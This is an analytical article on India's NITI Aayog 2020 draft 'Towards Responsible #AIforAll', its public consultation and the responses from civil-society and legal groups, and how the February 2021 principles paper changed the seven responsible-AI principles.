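# NITI Aayog's 2020 draft "Towards Responsible AI for All" and its public consultation

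## What the July 2020 draft proposed

"Towards Responsible #AIforAll" is a set of slides that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, issued for public comment in July 2020. In it, NITI Aayog surveyed the harms artificial intelligence (AI) can do, argued that Indian law already covers most of them, and proposed seven principles for responsible AI. It published two final papers in 2021, one on the principles in February and one on putting them into practice in August.

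### Background

NITI Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India) advises the government and publishes strategies, but it does not regulate. Its papers do not bind companies, ministries or courts, and a principle it proposes gains legal force only if Parliament or a regulator takes it up. The July 2020 draft, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll*, had even less standing, because NITI Aayog noted on the second slide that the content was for discussion only and did not necessarily reflect its own views.

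The draft built on the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (the 2018 strategy), a June 2018 discussion paper in which NITI Aayog introduced the theme "AI for All". The 2018 strategy mainly argued for adopting AI in five fields, which the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Leveraging Responsible Tech* lists as healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and urban mobility. Its 115 pages also covered privacy, security, ethics, fairness, transparency and accountability, according to *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* by Abraham, Hickok and colleagues. NITI Aayog later wrote in *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), the second consultation document, that the 2018 strategy had advocated responsible use of AI and proposed an oversight body, so the idea of an official body for AI ethics predates the July 2020 draft.

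In 2020, India had no statute on AI and no general statute on data protection. According to OpenGov Asia, the closest thing to an overarching framework was the draft Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019, which Parliament had not passed. In December 2020, a legal commentary on Mondaq (2020) noted that the government had still not issued a national policy document setting out a regulatory framework for AI. Meanwhile, regulators in individual sectors were working out their own rules. *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, written by Kakkar and Singh at National Law University Delhi, warned that this could leave India with a fragmented approach and argued for one set of principles across all sectors, similar to what NITI Aayog was offering.

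### Scope and method

NITI Aayog's draft opens by repeating the 2018 strategy's expectation that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 per cent by 2035, and its ambition to make India an "AI garage" for 40 per cent of the world, meaning a place where developers build social-sector products for export to other emerging economies. A slide of press headlines then presents concerns about AI, including a beauty contest whose AI judges marked down dark skin, a warning about deepfakes, and large American firms backing away from facial recognition. The only headline about India concerns a recruitment startup that hoped to become a "Google for people".

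The draft covers only "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems that solve one specific kind of problem that would ordinarily need a human expert. It excludes hypothetical machines with general human-level ability. It divides harms into direct and indirect impacts. Direct impacts affect citizens because they are subject to a particular AI system, as when someone collects their data or a biased recommendation deprives them of a job. Indirect impacts come from the spread of AI through society, as when automation removes jobs or deepfakes threaten social harmony. The draft treats direct impacts under seven "systems considerations" and indirect ones under two "societal considerations". NITI Aayog said it chose the seven from expert consultations, a desk review of AI deployments around the world, and interviews with agencies using AI in India. It prepared the draft, a set of slides, for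 an expert meeting on 21 July 2020.

### The seven systems considerations

NITI Aayog began with reliability. A test score measures how often a system is right but not how it reaches its answers. A model can score well by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that happens to hold in the data its developers collected but fails elsewhere, and then make significant errors in use. For example, a classifier might tell two animals apart by the ground they usually stand on, and misidentify one that appears somewhere new. The slide includes a picture that marks the parts of an image on which a classification depended.

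A related problem is that users may be unable to find out why a deployed system reached a given decision. Deep learning models are opaque (the "black box" phenomenon). Simple linear models can be interpreted but are usually less accurate, so developers often have to trade interpretability against accuracy. The draft uses cancer diagnosis as an example. NITI Aayog says an opaque system loses its users' trust, is hard to debug, maintain, and audit for compliance and liability, and may break sector rules.

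NITI Aayog discussed bias under the heading "Consistency across stakeholders". People hold cognitive biases that are unfair to certain groups, and NITI Aayog named religion, race, caste and gender. Because people design AI systems and train them on real-world examples, the same biases can enter the systems' decisions. Widely used systems then amplify any unfairness in them by making so many decisions so quickly. NITI Aayog's example was Amazon's tool for screening job applicants' résumés, which the company scrapped after it showed bias against women.

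The draft has a slide on wrongful exclusion from public services, and its argument depends on the difference between accuracy and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of people who should get a "yes" and do get one. A system can have high accuracy and very low recall. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 50 are entitled to it, a system that rejects everyone is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95 per cent and its recall is zero. NITI Aayog was worried that this sort of gap could shut citizens out of services that the state guarantees them.

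It is hard to establish who is accountable when an AI system's decision does harm, because many people shape the system's decisions at different stages of its life, and a system that keeps learning in use is also shaped by the setting in which it runs. According to NITI Aayog, this means that those who face no penalty have less reason to act responsibly, and the person harmed struggles to get a grievance heard. The draft's opening headlines include a relevant case, in which an investor sued after an AI system's automated trades cost him $20 million.

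The draft describes two privacy risks. The first is that developers might train a system on personal data without the explicit consent of the people concerned. The draft's example is DeepMind, Google's AI company, which developed an AI product using data on 1.6 million patients who had not consented before the data was transferred. The second is that outsiders might be able to work out sensitive information from a finished system's outputs, for which the draft cites a 2014 paper from the USENIX security conference.

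Security covers deliberate attacks. An attacker can tamper with a system's training data or give a trained system an input designed to make it respond wrongly, and both problems are worse when the system is opaque. NITI Aayog also listed "model steal" attacks, in which someone copies a proprietary model, as a threat to intellectual property.

### The two societal considerations

In its slide on jobs, NITI Aayog acknowledged that AI had already automated many routine jobs and cited a forecast that Indian workers' tasks have high potential for automation. It singled out manufacturing and IT services, which it credited with "10 million and 3 million jobs a year", without specifying whether it meant jobs held or jobs created. But it argued that earlier technologies had raised productivity and redefined jobs, and that countries which trained their workers and adapted their laws had fared better.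 Its only short-term proposal was to track how job profiles change, in India and abroad, so that policy could be based on data.

The draft's discussion of malicious use covered psychological profiling and propaganda. It did not discuss deepfakes separately, although NITI Aayog had given them as an example of indirect impact. It cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used the data of millions of people without their consent, and Myanmar, where hate speech and fake news on online platforms led to ethnic violence. As a legal remedy, it pointed to the Personal Data Protection Bill, which included duties for social media companies. It also noted that tools for detecting propaganda and hate speech work less well on posts in local languages, and called for research to address this.

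### The legal argument

NITI Aayog argued that many harms from AI are not new and that existing laws cover most of the consequences described in the seven systems considerations. It added that these laws still need to be reviewed. The Consumer Protection Act, for instance, holds sellers and makers to account, but India would need a framework for deciding who is accountable when an AI system is involved. A few sectors may also need their own rules. The draft's example is the state, which would have to explain how it reached any administrative decision it made using AI.

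NITI Aayog compared Singapore, the European Union and the United States, and found that each had a mix of voluntary AI guidelines, sector rules and general laws such as data protection statutes. Singapore's model governance framework was only a guide, and the EU had non-binding ethics guidelines alongside its binding data protection regulation. The United States had ten White House principles for federal agencies, older laws on credit, health and financial data, and a proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act.

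India's row in the comparison is thinner, and the entry for AI-specific guidelines is "Not yet defined". For sector rules, NITI Aayog listed the Medical Device Rules of 2017 and a circular from the securities regulator on AI in financial markets. For general laws, it listed the Consumer Protection Act, the Information Technology Act of 2000, the 2011 rules on sensitive personal data, the Right to Information Act and the Personal Data Protection Bill. Although the column is headed "What exists today?", Parliament had not yet passed the bill. The claim that privacy protection "largely exists" therefore relied partly on proposed legislation. NITI Aayog partly acknowledged this in the slide's heading, which refers to "gaps in legal protections".

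Readers interpreted the draft differently. The Press Trust of India, in India TV's *AI expected to boost India's annual growth by 1.3 per cent*, reported that existing legislation covers most of the consequences. Tanvi and Prakash, in *Summary and Analysis of NITI Aayog's Responsible AI Report*, understood the same material to mean that India needed AI-specific laws. The slides better support the news agency's reading, though they also include the qualifications to it.

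Besides legal remedies, the draft listed technical tools for managing the risks of AI, an approach the 2018 strategy had recommended. They included methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision; federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place; and toolkits from IBM and Google that check a data set or model for unfairness. NITI Aayog described the field as evolving and presented the tools as examples.

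### From the Constitution to seven principles

NITI Aayog argued that principles were needed alongside law and engineering because separate groups shape how AI develops. Government buys AI and makes policy, regulators oversee sectors, standard-setting bodies write technical norms, and citizens live with the results. A common set of principles would keep these groups working towards beneficial use.

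NITI Aayog drew the principles from three sources. It used cases of harm from around the world to identify the problems that mattered for India. It also looked to the standards of international bodies, such as UNESCO and the engineers' association IEEE, because compatible principles would help India collaborate with other countries. The third and distinctive source was the Constitution. India's Supreme Court has developed a doctrine of constitutional morality, under which the values of the Constitution override prevailing social attitudes. The Court relied on this doctrine in *Navtej Singh Johar v Union of India* (2018), when it decriminalised consensual gay sex. NITI Aayog inferred that principles for AI "flow from the constitution and all laws enacted thereunder".

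Basing the principles on the Constitution's fundamental rights answers the question of whose ethics a national code should contain. India is so divided by religion, caste and language that an appeal to shared values would settle little, and an appeal to majority opinion could license the discrimination that the draft warns against. The World Economic Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India*, an August 2020 article from the consultation's partner organisation, also presented the fundamental rights of Indian citizens as the basis of the principles. In *Comments on the Working Document*, a response from the research group Centre for Internet and Society, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon (2020) called the draft the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights. The slides do not show how the principles follow from those rights, and none matches an article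 of the Constitution to a principle. Fundamental rights chiefly restrain the state, so deriving duties for a private lender or hospital from them requires further argument.

The seven principles are:

1. Safety and reliability
2. Equality
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination
4. Privacy and security
5. Transparency
6. Accountability
7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values

NITI Aayog placed a single sentence above the principles, describing what they have in common as "the core principle of ensuring AI is used beneficially". The slide's only other text is a note that changing technology will require regular updates. As Tanvi and Prakash observed at the time, NITI Aayog did not explain the principles further; definitions came only in 2021. Most of the principles correspond closely enough to the systems considerations that a reader can guess their content. "Positive human values"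 is harder to guess because the slides do not identify the values or indicate who would decide them.

### Enforcement and the self-assessment guide

The draft only outlines how its principles would be enforced. NITI Aayog wanted an entity to update the principles as new uses and problems appear, and to guide the bodies that set standards and regulations. It recommended that a research institution fill this role, with experts in technology, the relevant sector, and law and policy. (By November 2020 it was proposing a new Council for Ethics and Technology instead.) Guidelines for particular sectors, which Tanvi and Prakash list as healthcare, finance and education, would come below this entity, followed by mechanisms inside individual public, private and research institutions. The slide on enforcement contains no penalties or timetable.

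The appendix is more practical. It holds an abridged self-assessment guide, which follows an AI system from the first idea to its daily operation.

| Stage | What the guide asks for |
|---|---|
| Problem scoping | Assess the potential "degree of harm" with social scientists and other experts; plan for errors and unintended consequences; set up a grievance mechanism; provide for public audit without exposing the system to manipulation; write down goals for equality, inclusion and explainability |
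| Data collection | Identify the rules that govern the data; document its sources and the steps taken on privacy; assess how representative it is |
| Data labelling | Account for variation and bias among the people who label the data |
| Data processing | Use only relevant data; mask personal and sensitive details |
| Training | Assess how explainable the model is; reflect the fairness goals; check that the model does not memorise sensitive data |
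| Evaluation | Test with sector and data experts; try adversarial inputs; compare error rates across sub-groups of the population |
| Deployment | Make the grievance mechanism easy to reach; assess real-world bias and feedback loops |
| Ongoing operation | Track performance and fairness over time; keep documentation; let third parties probe and review the system |

Some of this is specific. Comparing error rates across sub-groups, for instance, would expose wrongful exclusion that a high overall accuracy conceals. But the guide doesn't say how large a difference in error rates is unacceptable, and it doesn't assign anyone to check the answers. A company could complete it in good faith and still deploy a system that treats one group much worse than another.

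### Two versions of the draft

NITI Aayog's website holds a copy of the draft filed under November 2020, four months after its release. People who read the slides that summer used a file stored under July, and their accounts sometimes differ from the later copy.

The deadline for comments is the plainest difference. In the November copy NITI Aayog asked for comments by 20 August 2020. India TV, the government's AI portal IndiaAI, and Tanvi and Prakash, who consulted the July file on 1 August, all give 10 August. NITI Aayog therefore seems to have revised at least the notice at the front. (The date of 20 August is a puzzle in itself, because the extended deadline according to SFLC.in's *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* (2020) was 28 August.)

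The November copy also differs from the July draft in substance. The Press Trust of India report on India TV quoted a sentence from the draft saying that the government might pay for research on responsible AI and bring AI ethics into university courses. That sentence is not in the November copy. Mohandas and colleagues commented on university courses at slide 33 and on ethics committees (review groups attached to a single institution or project) at slides 36 to 39. Their slide numbers match the November copy as far as slide 29, where the principles appear, but not after that. Judging by its headings, the November copy has only about 35 slides, and its text never mentions an ethics committee.

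Both missing subjects appear in the enforcement draft, the second consultation document, where NITI Aayog recommended a model curriculum for universities and devoted four slides to the duties and membership of ethics committees, the same number that Mohandas and colleagues cite. This suggests that NITI Aayog moved its enforcement material into a separate document during the autumn and refiled a shorter first part. The evidence is not conclusive, because slides that consist of images can be lost when software extracts a file's text, and several example boxes in the November copy are blank, apparently for that reason. Tanvi and Prakash did not mention ethics committees in their summary of the July file, although a short summary may have left them out. Only a slide-by-slide comparison of the two files would settle the matter.

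Mohandas and colleagues criticised the principle of "AI not causing harm" on slide 29 as too limited. In the November copy, the same slide refers to AI being "used beneficially" and does not mention harm. Mohandas and colleagues may have paraphrased loosely, or NITI Aayog may have reworded the slide after they read it.

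## How the consultation ran and what respondents asked for

NITI Aayog consulted invited experts at meetings in December 2019 and July 2020, then opened the draft to public comment. Most of what outsiders know about the expert stage comes from SFLC.in, a Delhi legal services group that works on digital rights. On 5 August 2020, it filed a request under the Right to Information Act 2005 for details of the experts' role in the draft.

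### The expert meetings

In its reply, NITI Aayog disclosed a meeting that the draft does not mention. According to SFLC.in, the first consultation was a National AI Ethics Framework workshop on 13 December 2019, and the second was an online meeting on 21 July 2020. The World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution facilitated both. The December speakers included Sanjay S. Sharma of Accenture, Amit Sethi of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and Pavan Duggal, a Supreme Court lawyer. The July speakers were John Havens of IEEE and Gary Marchant, a law professor from Arizona (SFLC.in spells the name "Merchant").

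SFLC.in reports that only two civil society organisations attended "the event", the Observer Research Foundation and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy. It says this straight after describing the July meeting, so the count may not cover the December workshop. Both organisations do policy research, so on SFLC.in's account no group that speaks for welfare claimants or for people under police surveillance attended.

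The December workshop probably shaped the draft more than the July meeting did. The World Economic Forum wrote that NITI Aayog developed the document on the basis of the workshop, then presented it to AI ethics experts from around the world in July. It also described what experts had favoured, without saying who they were or which meeting they attended. The most popular idea was to sort uses of AI by risk and enforce the principles more strictly where the risk is higher. Several experts recommended internal ethics boards, self-assessment guides and external audits for companies. They also wanted review committees for research, like those in medicine. Experts had raised these ideas before the public commented, so their appearance in a later NITI Aayog paper is weak evidence that they came from a public submission.

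SFLC.in posted its account of the reply on 11 September 2020, after the last known deadline for comments, so people who commented in August had to judge the draft without knowing whose advice had gone into it.

### Dates, deadlines and the 30-day norm

NITI Aayog asked for comments, preferably by email to a named official. Tanvi and Prakash also directed readers to Civis, an online platform for public consultations, but they are the only source that mentions this option.

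Sources give different dates for the draft's release. Mohandas and colleagues, Tanvi and Prakash, and SFLC.in's page of comments all give 21 July, while SFLC.in elsewhere gives 29 July and 30 July. The 21 July date probably comes from confusing the release with the expert meeting, which the World Economic Forum says came first. The release was most likely on 29 or 30 July, but the exact day is unconfirmed.

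The first deadline was almost certainly 10 August, the date also given in SFLC.in's request for more time. One page, SFLC.in's summary of its comments, gives 31 July instead, which would have left the public a day or two to respond. The same page confirms the later extension to 28 August. The November copy, NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), gives 20 August. NITI Aayog may have extended the deadline twice, first to the 20th and then to the 28th, without updating the slides the second time. This would fit the dates, but it is a guess, since no source describes two extensions.

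SFLC.in wrote to Amitabh Kant, NITI Aayog's chief executive, to ask for an extension to at least 29 August. It cited the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy, which it said sets a 30-day period for all legislation and government policies that ministries release. A committee of senior civil servants adopted that policy in January 2014, and the government sent it to every ministry "for strict adherence", according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Legislative Impact Assessment* (2021), a written answer to Parliament.

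It is doubtful that the policy covered the draft. *A Score Card for Pre-Legislative Consultation* (Dandekar and Vasudev, 2025) describes the policy as a framework for both laws and policies, but the clauses it quotes concern draft legislation and rules, whereas NITI Aayog's draft was a slide deck from an advisory body. SFLC.in had a fair argument by analogy but could have enforced little. Ministries often ignored the norm even for bills. The newspaper The Hindu counted 301 bills introduced in Parliament since the policy began, of which 227 had no prior consultation. At least 40 of the other 74 did not meet the 30-day norm.

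By that standard, NITI Aayog did reasonably well. It originally allowed about eleven days for comments, then extended the window to about four weeks. The new deadline was one day before the date SFLC.in had requested, which suggests that the letter had some effect, though NITI Aayog's reason for the extension is unknown.

### The Centre for Internet and Society

The fullest public response came from the Centre for Internet and Society, the research group that had welcomed the draft's use of fundamental rights. Mohandas, Basu and Tandon announced in *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* (2020) that the submission had gone online on 14 August. In it, they wrote that earlier Indian documents had endorsed vaguer notions such as "ethical AI" in words only. They thought a constitutional approach could strengthen India's position in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, and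 set it apart from countries with authoritarian ideas about governing technology. Much of their criticism applies the standard NITI Aayog had chosen for itself. They argued that if the principles come from citizens' rights, the draft should look at AI from the citizen's position.

The clearest case is the word "user". NITI Aayog had asked whether users of a deployed system can understand why it made a decision. Mohandas and colleagues pointed out that the user of a predictive policing system, which forecasts crime, is a police officer, while the people it affects are those the police watch or stop. The draft did not distinguish between the two, so a developer could meet a duty to explain decisions to users by explaining them only to the police.

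Mohandas and colleagues also thought an explanation would not be enough even if it reached the right person. NITI Aayog had said that the state would need to explain administrative decisions made with AI, and they agreed that the Constitution requires this. But an official who uses such a system has power over the person affected, and an explanation doesn't change that. They contrasted policing with farming, where a farmer who gets alerts from an AI system is both its user and its beneficiary. They wanted regulation to depend on whether this imbalance exists. Where it does, the system's output should only assist a person or body that remains responsible for the final decision.

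For some uses, Mohandas and colleagues went further and asked NITI Aayog to consider a moratorium. They relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm justifies holding back before anyone has proved it. They set two conditions, a high potential for harm and effects that nobody can yet predict, and named policing and the courts as areas that meet both. The argument is strong there, since nobody can give back the months a defendant spent in jail because of a faulty score. It is weaker on when the moratorium would end. They would keep it until the effects "can be fully determined", which, read literally, might never happen, because much of the evidence about how a system behaves comes from using it. They did not say whether trials could go ahead or who would judge the results.

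They also argued that the draft acknowledged the growing role of private companies without considering how to hold them accountable, especially in public-private partnerships. They wrote that under Indian constitutional law, the state must answer to citizens for violations of fundamental rights whenever it is involved in a public function, even if a private partner carries it out. For instance, a state government that hired a company to screen benefit claims would keep its duties to the claimants. Mohandas and colleagues therefore wanted contracts to specify who is liable and how often audits take place, and to state that the developer might have to publish its source code if someone challenged the algorithm in court. They thought this would also benefit companies, which would know their risks before a project began.

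This partly solves the problem of deriving private companies' duties from fundamental rights. It covers a company doing the state's work, but not a bank that uses AI to sort its own loan applicants.

The submission asked for a general accountability framework that binds organisations using AI and covers the decisions they make with it, so that responsibility does not stop at "the AI system itself". It used the Algorithmic Accountability Act as its model. Mohandas and colleagues described this as a New York City bill but linked to the federal bill in Congress, which NITI Aayog had already listed in its comparison of countries.

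Mohandas and colleagues accepted that AI must avoid harm, but also wanted the principles to promote equity, agency and empowerment. They said designers should build systems that enable fundamental rights and do not force people to trade one for another, such as privacy for access to social protection. A benefits system could pay the right people on time, and so pass a narrow test of harm, but still make every claimant surrender personal data that the programme does not need.

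Mohandas and colleagues showed the same concern for people with little bargaining power in their comments on complaints. The draft had called for accessible grievance mechanisms. They replied that access to digital technology in India differs widely between urban and rural areas, and by gender and age. An online complaints form would be out of reach for many of the people most likely to need it. They asked for redress that people can seek without digital tools or knowledge of them, and for affected groups to take part in designing and running the systems. This is among the most practical requests in the submission, since an agency could act on it without a new law.

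They disliked the ambition to make India an "AI garage" for other emerging economies. Without a law on AI, they feared, developers would use Indians as "guinea pigs" for untested systems and compromise their fundamental rights. They wanted India to lead emerging economies in setting norms for AI instead. The two aims are compatible in principle, and the real objection is that NITI Aayog was promoting the "AI garage" before anyone had written the safety rules.

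Two requests about definitions are less convincing. The draft covered only "artificial narrow intelligence", and Mohandas and colleagues wanted a tighter definition so that regulators could fit rules to the technology. They proposed the one from their own research, a "dynamic learning system that can be used in decision making and actioning". This seems to exclude software that applies fixed rules, although such software can wrongly cut people off from a benefit just as a learning system can.

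They also found the split between direct and indirect impacts unclear, because the general spread of AI can have very tangible effects on people's lives. They proposed instead to separate direct discrimination, where someone uses a technology to discriminate on purpose, from disparate impact, where the discriminatory result is unintended. The complaint is fair, but the proposed categories sort only discrimination, by intent, and leave out harms such as data breaches. NITI Aayog was sorting harms of every kind by how they arise.

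Mohandas and colleagues also noted that women have a small share of formal employment and face a proportionally greater risk of losing work to automation, and said retraining should therefore take account of gender, caste, income and geography. They supported teaching AI ethics at universities, but wanted students to learn constitutional law, human rights norms and empirical research methods too. They liked the idea of ethics committees and asked which level of government these would belong to. They regretted that NITI Aayog had overlooked how AI could improve accessibility through voice interfaces and support for more languages.

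### SFLC.in and the Centre for Communication Governance

SFLC.in also raised accessibility, as part of a broader complaint that NITI Aayog had discussed only AI's harms. It suggested case studies on better government services, help for disabled and elderly people and for children with special needs, climate data, and disease control. This complaint was not its strongest, because the 2018 strategy had already argued at length for adopting AI, and a paper about responsibility can reasonably concentrate on what goes wrong.

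SFLC.in's main objection was that the draft contained no road map for legislation. The draft did not explain what rights or remedies a citizen harmed by an AI system would have, or how its seven principles would coexist with those of data protection. SFLC.in was largely right. NITI Aayog had listed the relevant statutes, and its self-assessment guide told developers to set up a grievance mechanism, but a mechanism that a company sets up voluntarily gives nobody a legal claim. SFLC.in also criticised NITI Aayog for citing consultations with experts without naming them, an omission it later partly remedied through a right-to-information request.

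The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi also responded. Its points are available through comments that Kakkar and Singh later wrote for the centre on the telecom department's "AI stack", a proposed set of technical layers for AI systems in India. They say those comments "draw heavily" on the response to NITI Aayog, with added analysis for the new subject. The general arguments very likely appeared in both, but any single recommendation could be new to the later comments. They date the earlier response to September 2020, after the last known deadline. But the file's web address includes an August folder, so the centre may have submitted in time.

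Kakkar and Singh wanted a higher regulatory threshold for government than for private users of AI, at least where a system directly affects fundamental rights. Their examples were welfare payments, surveillance, law enforcement and criminal sentencing. Unlike Mohandas and colleagues, they did not propose a general moratorium on such uses. They said the government should consult the public before deploying facial recognition in public places, and should deploy it, if at all, only for a specific purpose and within the limits set in *K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, the 2017 Supreme Court judgment on the right to privacy. Under that judgment, a state intrusion on privacy needs a law that authorises it, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. Indian courts already know how to apply this test, which is an advantage over a standard based on "fully determined" effects.

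Kakkar and Singh also explained more precisely why the Consumer Protection Act, NITI Aayog's own example, might fail. A person who claims compensation under product liability rules generally has to identify a defect and show that it caused the damage, and may be unable to do either if nobody can see how the system works. One remedy they suggested was to adjust the burden of proof so that consumers would not have to produce evidence that only the manufacturer could obtain.

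Kakkar and Singh worried about the "AI garage" because a system trained in one setting may work badly in another. This could affect both the systems India would export, built on Indian data, and those it would import from the United States, Europe and China. The problem also arises within India, where a diagnostic tool trained on records from well-equipped city hospitals may not suit a rural clinic. Kakkar and Singh asked for standards to check any system that moves between settings.

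For the principles themselves they proposed working tools:

- **Safety:** human oversight that increases with the risk, so that a person reviews each decision about a government benefit before it takes effect.
- **Equality and inclusion:** a checklist covering direct and indirect bias, which the organisation, an outside auditor or a regulator would apply depending on the risk.
- **Privacy and security:** a scheme for organisations to share information about failures.
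- **Transparency:** model cards, short documents that report how a trained model performed under various conditions and what it is suited for.
- **Accountability:** an AI ombudsperson, or a guided complaints process similar to the one for right-to-information requests.

They merged the draft's separate principles of equality and non-discrimination, and they offered no tool for "positive human values".

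### Industry and the unpublished comments

NASSCOM, the trade body for India's software industry, also submitted feedback on the July draft after hearing from members and consulting experts, according to its November blog post *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020). The post does not describe the feedback, and no public copy appears to exist. NASSCOM's comments on the enforcement draft do not show what it wanted in August. No individual company seems to have published a submission on the July draft, and the only known university submission is the Delhi centre's.

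Companies and academics had other ways to be heard. Accenture and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay supplied speakers for the December workshop. NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), the principles paper, acknowledges "legal inputs enabled by Microsoft". CeRAI, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, says that Balaraman Ravindran and colleagues there contributed to both final papers. These facts don't show what the contributors asked for, but they do mean that the public submissions, which come from digital-rights groups and a law school, are a skewed sample of the advice NITI Aayog received.

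NITI Aayog does not appear to have published the comments, a count of them or a reply. The Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy calls for a summary of feedback on the ministry's website, though the policy may not have covered this draft. Such omissions are common. Dandekar and Vasudev's organisation, Civis, scored 286 Indian consultations out of five for publishing a report or the responses afterwards, and the average was 1.59. Dandekar and Vasudev also describe using a right-to-information request to get unpublished comments. When Civis filed one about Kerala's 2023 draft IT policy, the state government handed over a list of every comment it had received. SFLC.in filed a request with NITI Aayog while the consultation was still open, but asked only about the experts.

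## What changed in the principles paper of February 2021

NITI Aayog turned the draft's slides into a prose paper, *Responsible AI #AIforAll* (2021), with footnotes, case studies and a longer self-assessment guide, but kept the structure. The principles paper goes through the same seven systems considerations in the same order, and most of the bullet points under them match the draft word for word. The seven principles have the same names. The paper still covers only narrow AI and still separates direct from indirect impacts.

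The case studies changed more. For privacy, NITI Aayog replaced DeepMind's patient data with Clearview AI, an American company that trained facial recognition on more than three billion images from social media and supplied it to police forces. For accountability, it added the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in 2018. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. NITI Aayog noted that it was hard to say whether the driver, the company or the technology was liable. The Myanmar case no longer appears under malicious use. The Cambridge Analytica case is longer and includes the number of Indian Facebook users affected, 562,455.

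NITI Aayog also filled part of a gap in the draft's constitutional argument by linking the considerations to specific articles. It cited Article 14 on equality, Articles 15 and 16 on discrimination, Article 21 on life, healthcare and privacy, and Article 38 on economic inequality. It presented them all as fundamental rights, although Article 38 is a directive to the state that courts cannot enforce. It also wrote that the Supreme Court considers transparent decision-making critical even for private institutions. That would help extend the principles to a private bank or hospital, but NITI Aayog cited no judgment. The list omits free speech and peaceful assembly. Police use of facial recognition at a protest would affect both rights, and Kakkar and Singh counted them among those that rules on AI must respect.

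### The definitions

The draft only named its principles. In the final paper, NITI Aayog defined each one:

1. **Safety and reliability:** AI should work as intended, with safeguards for everyone it affects and monitoring throughout its life. If it does unexpected harm, there should be ways to complain, receive care and get compensation.
2. **Equality:** AI systems must treat people equally if their circumstances are the same in the ways that matter to the decision.
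3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination:** AI should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of their identity, or deepen historic divisions such as those of religion, caste and sex. It should strive to avoid unfair exclusion from services. Anyone who receives an adverse decision should have an affordable and accessible way to challenge it.
4. **Privacy and security:** Developers should keep training data private and secure, and give access only to authorised people.
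5. **Transparency:** Developers should record how a system is designed and how it works, and open it to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible".
6. **Accountability:** Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system must be responsible for their actions. They should assess its risks and its direct and indirect impacts, set up internal audits (and external ones if required), and provide a way to complain.
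7. **Positive human values:** AI should promote positive human values and not disturb social harmony "in any way".

The February 2021 paper includes redress in three of its seven principles, while the draft dealt with it mostly in the self-assessment guide in the appendix. The paper also adds compensation, which matters because an apology alone does little for a family that has lost a benefit. But NITI Aayog did not say who would pay or what proof claimants would need.

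Several definitions are narrower than the problems they are meant to address. One of the systems considerations is whether people can understand why a system made a particular decision, yet the transparency principle covers only records and audits. A developer could let an auditor examine its system and still tell a rejected loan applicant nothing about the decision. The privacy principle covers training data but not the personal details a system processes once it is running. It also omits the attacks on finished models that NITI Aayog described elsewhere in the paper.

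The definition of positive human values is the weakest. It repeats the principle's name without identifying the values, then adds a ban on disturbing social harmony that is hard to reconcile with constitutional morality. That Supreme Court doctrine exists because protecting a minority's rights can upset the majority. For example, an AI tool that exposed caste discrimination in a town's hiring might well disturb community relationships, but the equality principle would still be a reason to use it.

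### Which requests NITI Aayog met

The table compares the main public requests with the wording of the two documents. The requests for beneficial uses and a legislative road map come from SFLC.in's *Comments on NITI Aayog's Working Document on Responsible #AIForAll*, and the rest come from Mohandas and colleagues.

| Request | July 2020 draft | Principles paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design AI to enable fundamental rights | "ensuring AI is used beneficially" | Systems "designed in a manner that enables fundamental rights" | Met, in almost the same words |
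| Separate users from the people affected | Can "users of the AI system" understand a decision? | Can "the relevant stakeholders" understand it? They include "people affected by the decisions" | Mostly met |
| Offer redress that needs no digital tools | "easy accessibility of grievance redressal mechanisms" | Redress "affordable and accessible to everyone irrespective of their background" | Partly met; no offline route specified |
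| Define AI | Only the label "Artificial Narrow Intelligence" | "constellation of technologies that enable machines to act with higher levels of intelligence" | Met, but with the 2018 strategy's definition |
| Show beneficial uses | Names a few adopters | Describes four Indian projects | Partly met; nothing on disability or climate |
| Discuss voice interfaces and more languages | Local languages appear only in connection with hate speech | "regional language chatbots or voice interfaces" for welfare services | Met in a passing mention |
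| Consider gender, caste and income when retraining workers | "tracking changes in job profiles" | Lifelong learning, and protection for people in new roles "such as gig workers" | Not met; gig workers added |
| Let AI only assist a responsible decision-maker | Plan for errors | Where harm could be high, "humans can get involved in the decision making process" | Partly met |
| Write liability and audits into contracts | Provide for public auditing | State the vendor's responsibilities in procurement documents; allow audits in the terms of service | Partly met; nothing on source code |
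| Replace the split between direct and indirect impacts | Direct and indirect impacts | The same split | Not met |
| Consider a moratorium in policing and the courts | None | None | Not met |
| Drop the ambition to be an "AI garage" | "AI Garage for 40% of the world" | India as "the test bed of AI innovations" | Phrase replaced, ambition kept |
| Set out a legislative road map | Legal protection "largely exists, but needs to adapt" | Some new laws may be needed; no timetable | Not met |

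The change from "users" to "relevant stakeholders" is substantive. NITI Aayog added that explanations must suit people from diverse backgrounds, and its longer self-assessment guide tells organisations to find out from stakeholders how much explanation they need. In predictive policing, those stakeholders would include the people the police stop as well as the officers. But the accountability principle still asks for assessments of a system's impact on "end-users". Read literally, this would allow a police force to assess only the effects on its own officers.

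NITI Aayog arguably used a better definition of AI than the one Mohandas and colleagues had proposed, which defined AI as a learning system. The 2018 definition treats learning as augmenting a machine's other abilities, so it leaves more room for software that follows fixed rules.

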